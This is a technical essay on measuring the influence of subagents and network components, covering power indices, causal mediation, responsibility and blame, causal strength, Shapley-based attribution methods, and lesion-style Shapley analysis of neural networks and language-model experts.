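Braham and Holler's approach seems safer for setting limits on a subagent whose preferences are unknown or might change, because an option it would never choose today could become attractive. But we need Napel and Widgrén's measure to predict what will happen if somebody alters the subagent's preferences. Felsenthal and Machover want a single method that starts from the decision rule and adds information about preferences where it is available, so that we can compare actual power with the power the rule alone provides. Napel and Widgrén's method meets this requirement, since it gives the Banzhaf measure when each member votes by an independent coin flip.

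### Influence through a follower

Persuasion changes how subagents vote. Grabisch and Rusinowska (2009), in *Measuring influence in command games*, model this by separating each member's inclination, or how it would vote if left alone, from its actual vote. An influence function maps all the members' inclinations to their votes. A member is a follower of a coalition if, whenever the coalition's members share an inclination, it votes that way.

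Their index of direct influence measures a coalition's influence on one member outside it. Among cases where the coalition's members agree with each other but the outsider is inclined the other way, it is the share in which the outsider votes with the coalition. Researchers can weight some cases more heavily than others. A second index covers opposite influence, where a member inclined to agree with the coalition votes against it.

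Suppose the agent does whatever A votes for, and D has no vote. If A follows D, then D controls every choice, even though D's Banzhaf measure is 0. Under the party rule, where A needs the support of B or C, D's control is incomplete. The table shows the probability that changing one subagent's inclination would change whether the agent acts, assuming the four inclinations are independent coin flips.

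| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody persuades anybody | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A follows D | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| A follows B and D when they agree | 3/8 | 5/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

In the second row, D has taken over all of A's influence. A's vote is still pivotal three quarters of the time, but A's inclination no longer affects how it votes. In the third row, A follows its inclination when B and D disagree. B now has the most influence, because it can affect the result through its vote and by helping to persuade A.

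If A instead always voted against D's inclination, changing D's inclination would still change the result three quarters of the time, but in the opposite direction. D would have just as much influence and could get what it wanted by pretending to want the opposite.

A subagent can influence another subagent without affecting the agent's choice. If D follows C, C's direct influence on D is 1, but this doesn't affect the choice because D has no vote. Grabisch and Rusinowska's index measures only the step from inclinations to votes, so we also need the decision rule to find the effect on the outcome. In the second row, D's inclination affects the choice indirectly through A, whose vote affects it directly.

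Longer chains of influence are harder to score. Grabisch and Rusinowska describe a method by Hu and Shapley that starts with a separate game for each member, showing who controls that member's choice. The method uses the Shapley–Shubik index to divide authority over each choice, then repeatedly passes each member's authority on to whoever controls that member, until the distribution stops changing.

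Suppose A can act only with D's approval, while D needs nobody's approval. A and D each have half the authority over A's choice, and D has all the authority over its own. In each round, A keeps half of its authority and passes the other half to D, which gives nothing back, so A ends up with a score of 0. That score badly understates A's influence, because A can always refuse to act.

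## What do causal measures of influence add?

Hu and Shapley's method gave A a score of 0 because it followed authority from member to member and left out what would happen if A refused. A causal model covers both. It has a variable for each subagent's state and one for the agent's choice. Each variable has an equation that determines it from the variables that directly affect it. Intervening on a subagent replaces its equation with a chosen value and keeps the other equations the same, so we can work out how the rest of the agent would respond. The decision rule is only the last of these equations, and the others describe how the subagents affect one another, by persuasion, copying or anything else.

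### Direct and indirect effects

In the party example, the person stays three hours if A and C say yes, four if B does too, and doesn't go if A says no. Suppose C always says yes, and B thinks about food only once A has said the evening is free, so B says yes exactly when A does. A then affects the length of the stay both directly and through B.

A's total effect is the change when we switch A from no to yes and let B respond. For the direct effect, we switch A but keep B at no, where it would have been without the switch. For the indirect effect, we leave A at no and switch B to yes, as if A had said yes. Write Y(a, b) for the hours spent at the party when we set A to a and B to b, and B(a) for B's answer when we set A to a:

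Total effect: Y(yes, B(yes)) − Y(no, B(no)) = 4 − 0 = 4

Direct effect: Y(yes, B(no)) − Y(no, B(no)) = 3 − 0 = 3

Indirect effect: Y(no, B(yes)) − Y(no, B(no)) = 0 − 0 = 0

The direct and indirect effects add up to three hours, one short of the total, because the fourth hour needs a yes from both A and B. We can count that hour as indirect by measuring the indirect effect with A at yes, where changing B's answer from yes to no shortens the stay by an hour. This splits the total into three hours direct and one indirect. If we instead measure the direct effect with B at yes, all four hours are direct. The model gives no reason to prefer either split. The two would agree if each yes added a fixed number of hours regardless of the other subagents' answers.

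Pearl (2013) points out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that we can isolate a direct effect by holding the intermediate variables constant, but that in nonlinear models we can't isolate an indirect effect by holding anything constant. The definition of the indirect effect therefore gives B the answer it would have given under a different A. A simpler quantity, the controlled direct effect, fixes B at a value we choose. It is three hours when B is fixed at no and four hours when B is fixed at yes. It is the better guide to what A could still do if somebody took control of B.

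With more subagents, influence can take many routes, and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) defines the effect along any chosen set of them. Records of past decisions may not be enough to find this effect. Suppose A persuades D, and D both persuades B and casts its own vote. To isolate the route through B, we need to know what the agent would decide if B heard from a persuaded D while an unpersuaded D voted. No actual decision has D in both states, and *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof that the effect generally can't be identified from data when this pattern occurs. If we know the equations for the subagents and the decision rule, we can still calculate the effect by using the persuaded value of D in B's equation and the unpersuaded value in the decision rule.

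### Responsibility for one decision

If A, B and C instead decide independently and all say yes, B and C each have a total effect of 0, because either one's yes is enough. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by measuring how far a member is from being pivotal. Let k be the smallest number of other variables we must change to make the outcome depend on the member. These changes must not alter the outcome while the member keeps its actual state. The member's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), or 0 if no set of changes works.

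A is already pivotal, so k is 0 and A's degree of responsibility is 1. B becomes pivotal once C switches to no, and C becomes pivotal once B switches to no, so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2 for each of them.

Abizadeh and Vetta's recursive measure gives the same three scores, but the two measures differ widely in large groups. When 101 subagents decide by majority and all say yes, 50 others must switch before any one is pivotal, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/51, about 2%, compared with about 50% on the recursive measure. The degree of responsibility also depends on how close the vote was. In Chockler and Halpern's example of an election with 11 voters, each of the winner's supporters has a degree of 1/6 after an 11–0 result and 1 after a 6–5 result.

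Engineers can also use the degree of responsibility to look for weak points. A component with a degree of 1 can change the outcome by failing alone. If no component has a degree above 1/3, the outcome survives the failure of any two. But finding k can take a long search. Even when every variable is yes or no, the problem is as hard as others that have no known efficient solution.

A degree of responsibility describes one actual decision, but we can average it over possible decisions, as the Banzhaf measure does with pivotal votes. The agent acts when all three say yes, when only A and B do, and when only A and C do. If these cases are equally likely, A's average responsibility is 1. B's responsibility is 1/2, 1 and 0 in the three cases, so its average is 1/2, and C's average is the same. Coleman's power to prevent action uses the same three cases but gives B and C only 1/3 each, because it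 counts a member only when its vote is already pivotal.

When the average uses the probabilities an agent assigned before acting, Chockler and Halpern call it the degree of blame. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Someone investigating a particular action by an agent would want the subagents' responsibility for that action, while someone deciding in advance which subagents to watch would want their average responsibility.

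The degree of responsibility assigned for a single decision also depends on how much detail the model includes. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. A model that records only the two throws gives each of them a degree of 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to 0. Suzy's rises to 1, because if we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit, whether the bottle breaks depends on her throw. This means considering a case where Suzy doesn't throw and Billy throws but misses. If we exclude that case because Billy never misses, Suzy's degree returns to 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that takes account of how normal such hypothetical cases are. Like the model that records only throws, a model that records only votes leaves out too much detail to distinguish a subagent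 whose argument settled the decision from one that was about to make the same argument.

The measure is also coarse, since it gives a degree of 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern mention work on a version based on the Shapley value to separate these cases. They also suggest giving more responsibility to heavier contributors, but their example doesn't support this. A porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another dumps 100. They put both people's responsibility at 1/2. But the porch would have held if either had stayed away, so both have a degree of 1 under their original definition and under the weighted formula they propose. That seems right, because two subagents with 900 and 100 votes have equal influence if the agent needs all 1,000 votes to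 act.

### When effects cancel

Suppose two subagents each vote yes or no by flipping a fair coin, and the agent acts if exactly one votes yes (an exclusive-or rule). Changing either vote always reverses the agent's decision. But a subagent's yes vote contributes +1 when the other votes no and −1 when the other votes yes. These contributions cancel, so the Banzhaf measure and the Shapley value are both 0 for each subagent.

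Treating an absent subagent as a coin flip, instead of as a no, doesn't solve the problem. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Causal Shapley Values* that each bit then gets a score of 1/4 when the exclusive-or is 1 and −1/4 when it is 0. The scores for each decision are non-zero, but averaging them over many decisions gives 0 again.

The average causal effect, a standard measure in statistics, has the same weakness. It is the probability that the agent acts when we force a subagent to say yes, minus the probability when we force it to say no. Here both probabilities are 1/2, so the effect is zero. A signed average shows whether a subagent pushes the agent toward or away from acting, but it doesn't show how often the subagent's vote matters.

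### Cutting a connection

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, propose a measure that is never negative, so influences can't cancel out. They picture each arrow in a causal graph as a wire. To measure the influence carried by the wire from X to Y, they cut it and feed the open end an independent copy of X, a random signal that takes each value as often as X does but is unrelated to X's current state. They compare this to giving the same number of vaccine doses to people chosen at random instead of to those who asked for them.

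The causal strength of the connection is the relative entropy between the original distribution of the variables and the distribution after the cut. If z stands for the states of Y's other direct causes, the formula is

Strength(X → Y) = Σ P(x, y, z) log₂ [P(y | x, z) / Σ P(x′) P(y | x′, z)]

The outer sum runs over all combinations of states and the inner one over the values x′ of the copy. The result is in bits and is 0 when the cut changes nothing. Under the exclusive-or rule, the votes fix the choice before the cut, so the numerator is 1. After the cut, both choices are equally likely, so the denominator is 1/2. Each connection therefore has a strength of log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

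If A, B and C vote by independent coin flips under the party rule, their strengths are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 of a bit, which match their Banzhaf measures. When A is pivotal, cutting its connection turns a determined outcome into a coin flip, a difference of one bit. Otherwise, the cut has no effect. The match holds for any fixed yes/no rule with fair, independent votes, except that strength counts every pivotal position as positive, including those the signed Banzhaf formula counts as negative.

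The two numbers differ when yes and no votes aren't equally likely. If A says yes 90% of the time, it is still pivotal with probability 3/4, but its causal strength falls to about 0.35 bits. If A always says yes, its causal strength is 0, although it could veto every action. Janzing and colleagues accept this result. They distinguish factual influence from potential influence and prefer to measure factual influence, because data provide little information about the effects of states that rarely occur. Causal strength is therefore unsafe as the only check on a subagent that has not yet used its veto.

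They list five postulates for a measure of this kind, without claiming that every reasonable measure must satisfy them:

- If a set of connections has zero strength, we can delete it and the remaining causal graph still fits the distribution.
- If X is Y's only cause and nothing else links them, the strength is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.
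- The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how those causes vary together.
- The strength is at least the mutual information between X and Y once we know Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of connections has zero strength, so does every part of it.

In the exclusive-or case, the average causal effect fails the first postulate because it is zero for both connections, even though the choice depends on them.

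Mutual information isn't enough by itself either, because it can be high for a subagent that has no effect on the choice. Suppose an agent always chooses what subagent h1 says, and a second subagent, h2, always copies h1 but has no vote. If h1 says yes half the time, h2 shares one bit of information with the choice. Conditional mutual information measures how much information each subagent's state gives about the choice when the other's state is already known. It brings h2 down to 0, but h1 falls to 0 as well, because anyone who knows h2's state already knows h1's. Causal strength gives 1 bit to h1's connection to the choice and 0 to h2's. In general, it equals conditional mutual information when the causes are independent, and corrects that measure's underestimate when they aren't.

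A value in bits is hard to interpret on its own. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), an information-theoretic paper with the same main title as Pearl's, recommends pairing any causal measure with an easily interpretable question it answers. For causal strength, the question is what happens if noise replaces a subagent's signal. Replacing the signal with a constant no can have quite a different effect. Suppose B copies C under the party rule, and A and C flip fair coins. If we force B to say no every time, the agent's choices never change. But B's connection has a strength of 1/4 of a bit, because a random B sometimes says yes when C says no, which can start an action that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

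Redundancy is a problem for this measure too. Suppose three subagents copy the same coin flip and the agent follows the majority. Cutting any one connection changes nothing, so each has a strength of 0. Cutting two gives about 0.4 bits, and cutting all three gives 1 bit. The postulates allow this, since the last one only requires that every part of a zero-strength set also have zero strength. As with leave-one-out effects, we have to test groups. Individual strengths can also add up to more than the strength of the group. If both inputs to an exclusive-or copy the same coin flip, the choice is always no. Each connection has a strength of 1 bit, because cutting it makes the choice random, but cutting both also gives only 1 bit.

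Causal strength is an average over decisions, and *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) objects that it doesn't show how influence varies from one decision to the next. For instance, A's average is 3/4 of a bit, but its influence is 1 bit whenever B or C says yes and zero when both say no. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a version of causal strength that applies to one state at a time.

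A subagent can have a strong connection to the agent's decision without contributing any information of its own. If D flips a coin, A repeats the result and the agent does what A says, the connections from D to A and from A to the agent each have a strength of 1 bit, although A adds nothing. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) separates the information that a variable inherits from its causes from the information that it generates itself, which attributes the whole bit to D. Someone who wants to stop the agent from acting can still intervene on either connection.

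### What does it mean to know a coalition's states?

So far, we have mostly counted the members outside a coalition as voting no. Methods for explaining machine-learning models often treat their states as unknown instead. The value v(S) is then the average output given only the states of the members of S, and the Shapley value divides the difference between the actual output and the overall average among the members.

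We can take that average by conditioning, which uses only the occasions when the members of S were in their actual states, or by intervening, which sets them to those states and lets everyone else vary as usual. The idle copy shows how much this difference matters. Suppose h1 and h2 have both just said yes, so the choice is 1 (act).

| States we know | v by conditioning | v by intervening |
|---|---|---|
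| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| h1 only | 1 | 1 |
| h2 only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two subagents share a total credit of 1/2. If we condition, knowing one subagent's answer tells us as much as knowing both, so each gets 1/4, or half the credit. If we instead intervene to set h2 to yes, h1 can still say no, so h1 gets all the credit and h2 gets none.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this example to argue for intervening, on the grounds that an input a function ignores should get no credit and conditioning breaks that rule. The null player axiom doesn't prevent this, because it applies to v. In the conditioning column, h2 raises v when it joins the empty coalition, so it isn't a null player in that game, even though the agent ignores it.

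SHAP is a popular software package for explaining predictions. Its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined v by conditioning but calculated it by averaging over the other inputs as if they were independent, and regarded this as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the averaging is the right definition, and that attempts to improve it by conditioning more accurately make the explanations worse.

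They support this with experiments on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of people's movements, in which intervening came closer to the correct credit. The experiments add little to the argument because they used linear models and defined an input's correct credit as its coefficient times its distance from its average, which is exactly what intervening gives for such models. Someone who thought that h2 deserved credit for predicting the choice would reject that definition.

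*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes conditioning as the natural choice for measuring how well an input predicts the output in the data as they are, and intervening as the natural choice for debugging and causal reasoning. If we could observe only h2, we would know every choice the agent made, so h2 would be good to monitor, but intervening on it would be useless.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that both approaches have drawbacks. Conditioning requires a model of how the inputs vary together. Intervening creates combinations that never otherwise occur, such as a yes from h1 with a no from h2. This is harmless if we know the decision rule, but a trained model may behave strangely on such combinations. The same problem arises when choosing replacement values inside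 a network.

### Credit for causes further upstream

If the choice is still whatever h1 says, but h1 copies h2, then forcing h2 to say yes would make the agent act. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum's method would still assign h2 zero influence, because they deliberately ignore how the inputs affect one another. They distinguish real-world features from the numbers entered into a program, and anyone can change one of those numbers without changing the others.

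Heskes and colleagues keep the causal links between inputs. In their version, v(S) is the average output when we set the members of S to their actual states and let everything downstream respond. They also split each member's credit into two parts. The direct part is the change in average output from setting that member's state while the other unset states vary as before. The indirect part is the further change that occurs because those states respond.

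In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) define v by conditioning, but average only over the orders of joining in which causes come before their effects. The resulting values satisfy all the Shapley axioms except symmetry.

The table gives h1's and h2's shares of credit, in that order, when both say yes and the agent does what h1 says.

| | h2 copies h1 | h1 copies h2 | Both copy a third source |
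|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Intervening, links ignored | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Causal Shapley values | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The first two methods give the same answer however the copying came about. Causal Shapley values give h2 credit only where changing h2 would change the choice. In the middle column, h2's half is entirely indirect and h1's is entirely direct. When h1 copies h2, the asymmetric method gives h2 all the credit. In the last column it gives h2 half the credit even though h2 doesn't affect the choice, because conditioning can't distinguish a common source from an effect. Heskes and colleagues note that one can restrict the orders of joining and also intervene instead of conditioning, since the two choices are independent, and so avoid this error.

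One test of these methods used a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted about 6,100 rentals for a day in October 2012 and about 6,200 for a day in December. Both days were about 13°C, which is cool for October and warm for December. The method that ignores causal links credited mainly the temperature for both predictions. Asymmetric Shapley values credited mainly the season, which affects the temperature. Causal Shapley values credited both the season and the temperature, and explained the two days differently.

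Heskes and colleagues' version seems the better default for subagents, because subagents are parts of the same system and changing one may change the others. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum's distinction makes sense for a program whose user can type in any numbers. Ignoring the links between subagents is still the right choice for studying the decision rule by itself.

One advantage of the asymmetric method is that, when events clearly follow one another in time, it gives most of the credit or blame to the first cause, as people often do. Another is that it works with partial knowledge of the causal order. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that if we know of just one input that comes before the rest, we can put it first and average over all orders of the others. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for calculating both asymmetric and causal Shapley values, says that both methods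 require the user to supply at least a partial causal order. Causal Shapley values also require the user to specify whether inputs on the same level of that order share a hidden common cause.

But the asymmetric scores can jump when nothing of substance has changed. In the exclusive-or case, each bit gets 1/4 when the output is 1. If we place the first bit before the second in the causal order, with a link of zero strength between them, the first bit's score drops to 0 and the second's rises to 1/2. Knowing only the first bit reveals nothing about the output, so the second gets all the credit, even though the method is meant to favour early causes.

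All these methods give each subagent one total, so opposing effects can cancel out. If A's yes adds two hours to the stay directly but also annoys B, who then cuts the stay by two hours, A's total effect is 0. *Shapley Flow* (2020) assigns credit to the connections in the causal graph instead of the variables. In its analysis of one person in an income dataset, age looked unimportant under the other methods because its effects along different connections had opposite signs. Scores for each connection can also help us decide where to intervene. In the example above, we could lengthen the stay by keeping A's answer from B.

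Similar methods can measure how agents affect one another without a score for the final outcome. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the moves of several game-playing agents one at a time in different orders, and record how each move changes the probabilities of the other agents' actions. In their illustration, one player steps on a key that opens a lock, and its teammate becomes more certain of taking the newly opened path. The first player gets credit for that gain in certainty. The paper reports that such scores tend to pick out behaviour that helps the team succeed, but a gain in certainty is only a proxy for success, because a player could also make its teammate more certain of a bad move.

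## How is a component's influence measured inside a trained network?

To score the parts of a trained neural network, researchers must first determine the function v by experiment. A network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron's output, called its activation, depends on activations in earlier layers and on weights learned in training. To measure v(S), an experimenter lets the components in S run normally, overwrites the activations of all the others and scores the network's output.

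Measuring a component's influence inside a trained network requires choosing which components are the players, what to score, what to substitute for a missing component, and which inputs to run. Two papers can report different Shapley values for the same network because their choices define different games.

### Players, outcomes and inputs

The players can be single neurons or larger parts. In an image network, they are often filters, each of which responds to one pattern anywhere in the image. In a language model, they can be attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, or experts, which are alternative subnetworks within a layer. Only a few experts process each piece of text.

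Treating a large component, such as a whole expert, as a single player hides the differences among its parts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) traces specialisation in particular subjects to individual neurons within and across experts. When the researchers kept only the three quarters of those neurons they ranked most important, six models retained about 90% to 98% of their performance. The researchers couldn't have worked out which neurons to remove from a single score for each expert.

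The choice of outcome matters even in a simple network. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and usually picks the word with the highest one. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the logit of an alternative. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the margin, and the rest of the network contributes −1. The margin is 5 when all three neurons work, and falls to 3, 1 and −1 as we remove them one by one. If v is the margin, each neuron's marginal contribution is always 2, so its leave-one-out effect, Banzhaf measure and Shapley value are all 2.

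Now let v be 1 if the model picks the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Any one of the three neurons is enough for a correct answer, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. If the rest of the network contributes −5 instead of −1, the model needs all three, and each leave-one-out effect is 1. The neurons therefore seem redundant in the first case and essential in the second, although each adds 2 to the margin in both. The Banzhaf measure and the Shapley value don't show this change because, as with three equal subagents, each gives the same result whether one neuron is enough or all three are necessary.

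Researchers can also measure a component's influence on one input or average it over many. A score for one input helps explain a particular choice, while an average shows what the network generally relies on. By additivity, a component's Shapley value for average performance is the average of its Shapley values for the separate inputs. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) suggest in *Neuron Shapley* that hospitals that can't share patient data could therefore each score a network's components on their own patients and pool only the scores. But an average can hide influence, because a component that helps on half the inputs and does equal harm on the other half scores 0.

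A network with no working components can still score above zero. One of Ghorbani and Zou's networks classified faces into two groups, and the test faces were split 40 to 60 between them, so a network that always gave the same answer would be right 40% or 60% of the time. The Shapley values therefore have to add up to v for the full network minus v for the empty coalition.

### What to write over a missing component

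Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 2.4 and 2.6 on every question, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the margin. Replacing the activation with zero lowers the margin by about 2.5. Replacing it with the neuron's mean, or with its value on another question, changes the margin by 0.2 at most.

Both measurements are correct. Zeroing the neuron's signal tests whether the answer depends on the signal being there. Replacing the signal with its mean, or with its value from another question, tests whether the answer depends on how the neuron responds to this particular question. Similarly, a subagent that always says yes has a causal strength of 0, even if it could veto every action.

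A third option is patching, which replaces the component's activation with its activation on another, deliberately chosen input. This shows how the network would behave if the component responded as it does to that other input while the rest of the network ran on the current one.

None of these replacements is neutral. A neuron whose output is always either 0 or 10 might have a mean of 5, a value it never takes. Values from another input are individually realistic, but later layers may never receive that combination in normal use. Ghorbani and Zou replaced each removed filter's output with its mean because zeros would also change the average signal that the next layer receives. They didn't retrain the network after removing filters, so their scores measure each filter's influence in the existing network, not how well the network could learn to work without it.

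### How many coalitions have to be measured?

With 12 components, researchers can measure all 4,096 coalitions and calculate any of the scores exactly. With 256, there are about 10⁷⁷ coalitions, so they usually estimate Shapley values from random orders. For each order, they start with the full network, remove the components one at a time, and credit each with the resulting drop in v. A complete order of n components takes n + 1 measurements and gives one marginal contribution for each component.

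The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. If a component's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, averaging over 1,000 orders leaves a standard error of about 0.3 points. That may be precise enough to find a few dominant components, but not to rank hundreds of minor ones. One check is to repeat the estimate with more orders. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* compared scores from 1,000 orders with scores from 10,000 and found a correlation of 1.

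Ghorbani and Zou use two shortcuts for large networks. They stop measuring an order once the network's performance falls below a threshold, and count the remaining contributions as zero. They also keep a confidence interval for each filter and continue sampling only those whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. On a network with 2,976 filters, plain sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter. The second shortcut cut this to under 10,000 for most filters, and stopping early reduced the computation roughly tenfold again. Because the second shortcut takes few samples of filters outside the top 100, it is better suited to finding influential filters than to measuring small influences precisely.

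### Reusing measurements for Banzhaf scores

The Banzhaf measure allows a different way to reduce the number of measurements, because each measurement of v can be used to estimate every player's score. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, draw coalitions by flipping a fair coin for each player. They estimate a player's score as the average of v over the coalitions that include the player, minus the average over those that don't.

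In the party example, the average stay is 1½ hours over the four coalitions that include B and ¾ of an hour over the four that don't, so B's Banzhaf measure is ¾ of an hour. The same eight stays give 2¼ hours for A and 1¼ hours for C. Wang and Jia prove that no way of sampling coalitions makes such a difference of averages equal the Shapley value.

Sampling marginal contributions separately for each player requires a number of measurements that grows slightly faster than the number of players to guarantee a given accuracy. Reusing each measurement for every player reduces this to growth with the logarithm of the number of players. This guarantee covers the worst case, and sampling orders can still be better in practice. For example, suppose 256 components each add exactly 1/256 to v. A single random order finds every score exactly with 257 measurements. With reuse, even 10,000 measurements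 leave a standard error of about 16% of each score, because v also varies with the other 255 components.

Wang and Jia also argue for the Banzhaf measure because it tolerates errors in v. They consider pairs of players where, for every size of coalition, adding one player raises v by more on average than adding the other, and calculate how large the errors, taken together, must be before they can reverse the pair's ranking. With 12 players, this threshold is about 7 times as large for the Shapley value as for the leave-one-out effect, and 32 times as large for the Banzhaf measure. The Banzhaf measure tolerates the largest errors because it weights all coalitions equally, so no small set of bad measurements can dominate the result.

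Their experiments treated labelled training images, rather than parts of a network, as the players. The value v of a coalition was the accuracy of a network trained on those images, and this accuracy varies between training runs. When 20 images were ranked in each of five runs, the average correlation between runs was 0.86 for the Banzhaf measure, 0.04 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for the leave-one-out effect. A more stable ranking isn't always more useful, though, and the Shapley value was better than the Banzhaf measure at finding mislabelled examples on 4 of 13 datasets.

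This advantage probably matters less for components of a trained network. Nobody retrains the network between measurements, so running the same coalition on the same inputs gives nearly the same result each time. Some noise remains if researchers test each coalition on a different random batch of inputs or draw replacement values at random.

A bigger problem for the Banzhaf measure is that its typical coalition leaves only about half the components working. Stopping early cut Ghorbani and Zou's computation by a factor of about ten, which suggests that their network was already useless for most of each removal order. A Banzhaf score for such a network would mostly compare one broken network with another. Setting p close to 1 in Straffin's model would instead measure influence in a network that still mostly works.

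### From damaged nervous systems to language models

Neuroscientists began scoring coalitions because damaging one part at a time revealed too little. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, questioned whether single lesions were adequate even for simple neuronal systems. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. Each experiment disables a set of elements, and v is the system's performance with the rest. They applied the method to a model of the circuit that controls a lamprey's swimming, and to experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

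Biologists can rarely test every coalition. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) reanalysed an earlier study in which researchers destroyed neurons in a roundworm with a laser and tested whether it could still find various chemicals. Eight pairs of neurons have 256 coalitions, but the study covered only 31. Kaufman and colleagues fitted a regression model to those 31 and used it to predict the rest. In tests on held-out experiments, the model explained 65% to 80% of the variance, depending on the chemical. One pair, called ASE, contributed most for all four chemicals. Another, ASH, had a negative score, so on average the worm found chemicals more easily without it. The reliability of the scores depends on the predictions, although random errors partly cancel when averaged over coalitions.

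Researchers can test any coalition of components in an artificial network, so they don't have to predict the results of missing experiments. Ghorbani and Zou scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, by Shapley value. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters cut the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

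Ghorbani and Zou also scored filters for their effect on particular kinds of behaviour. For a network that guessed gender from faces, they set v to accuracy on a test set balanced by gender and skin colour. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, with only a small loss on the original test set. In another experiment, v measured an attacker's success at fooling Inception-v3 with tiny changes to photographs. Removing the 16 most exploited filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the change could design a new attack.

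These removals show that the top filters matter a great deal as a group, but not that the scores divide credit correctly among them. When filters were ranked instead by how sensitive the output is to small changes in each one, about twice as many had to be removed to reduce Inception-v3 to guessing. Shapley values were therefore better for finding a damaging group of filters, though nobody compared them with a direct search for the most damaging group.

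*Neuron Shapley* gives each filter one number for one outcome. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) extend the multi-perturbation method to outputs with many parts. For a network that generates faces, they let v be the whole set of images it produced and applied the Shapley formula to each pixel separately. This gives each of 1,987 filters a map of its contribution to every pixel.

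Dixit and colleagues grouped filters with similar maps and set whole groups to zero. Removing the group for brown hair produced people with blond hair, and removing the group for teeth produced closed-lip smiles. A map of a group's contribution doesn't show what will appear after the group is removed, because that depends on the remaining filters.

They also scored the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight experts each. They drew 1,000 random orders, or about 256,000 coalitions. This took just under nine days on one graphics processor, roughly three seconds per coalition. Average accuracy on their tasks was 87.8%, so the average expert's share of that accuracy can't be more than about 0.3 percentage points, and small differences in rank could easily be sampling error.

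A few experts had much more influence than the rest. Removing one expert from an early layer lowered accuracy by 16%, while removing the seven others in its layer had little effect. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. Removing the top 40 experts left the model unable to solve any of the problems.

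Researchers can calculate Shapley values for attention heads without removing anything from the network. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) builds its game from entropies, which measure how much the heads' patterns of attention vary. It then approximates each head's Shapley value from single heads and pairs of heads. A head could score highly because its attention varies a lot, even if the model's answer never depends on that head.

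*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a separate classifier to predict from attention patterns whether a language model's output is correct. The SHAP scores measure how each head affects the classifier's prediction, not how it affects the language model's output. A head's pattern may be a good sign of an error without causing it, so the researchers also set groups of high- and low-scoring heads to zero in the language model and check whether its output changes.

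*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) plans a similar check for features learned by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The study will treat these features as the players and compare their SHAP scores with the measured effects of removing or amplifying them, using the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

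### Every subset of twelve neurons

A 2026 essay by the company Goodfire described a language model that correctly answered "Scar" when asked a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 related neurons made it answer "Simba", while removing 18 random ones didn't. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires. He selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and measured the effect of intervening on every subset of each group.

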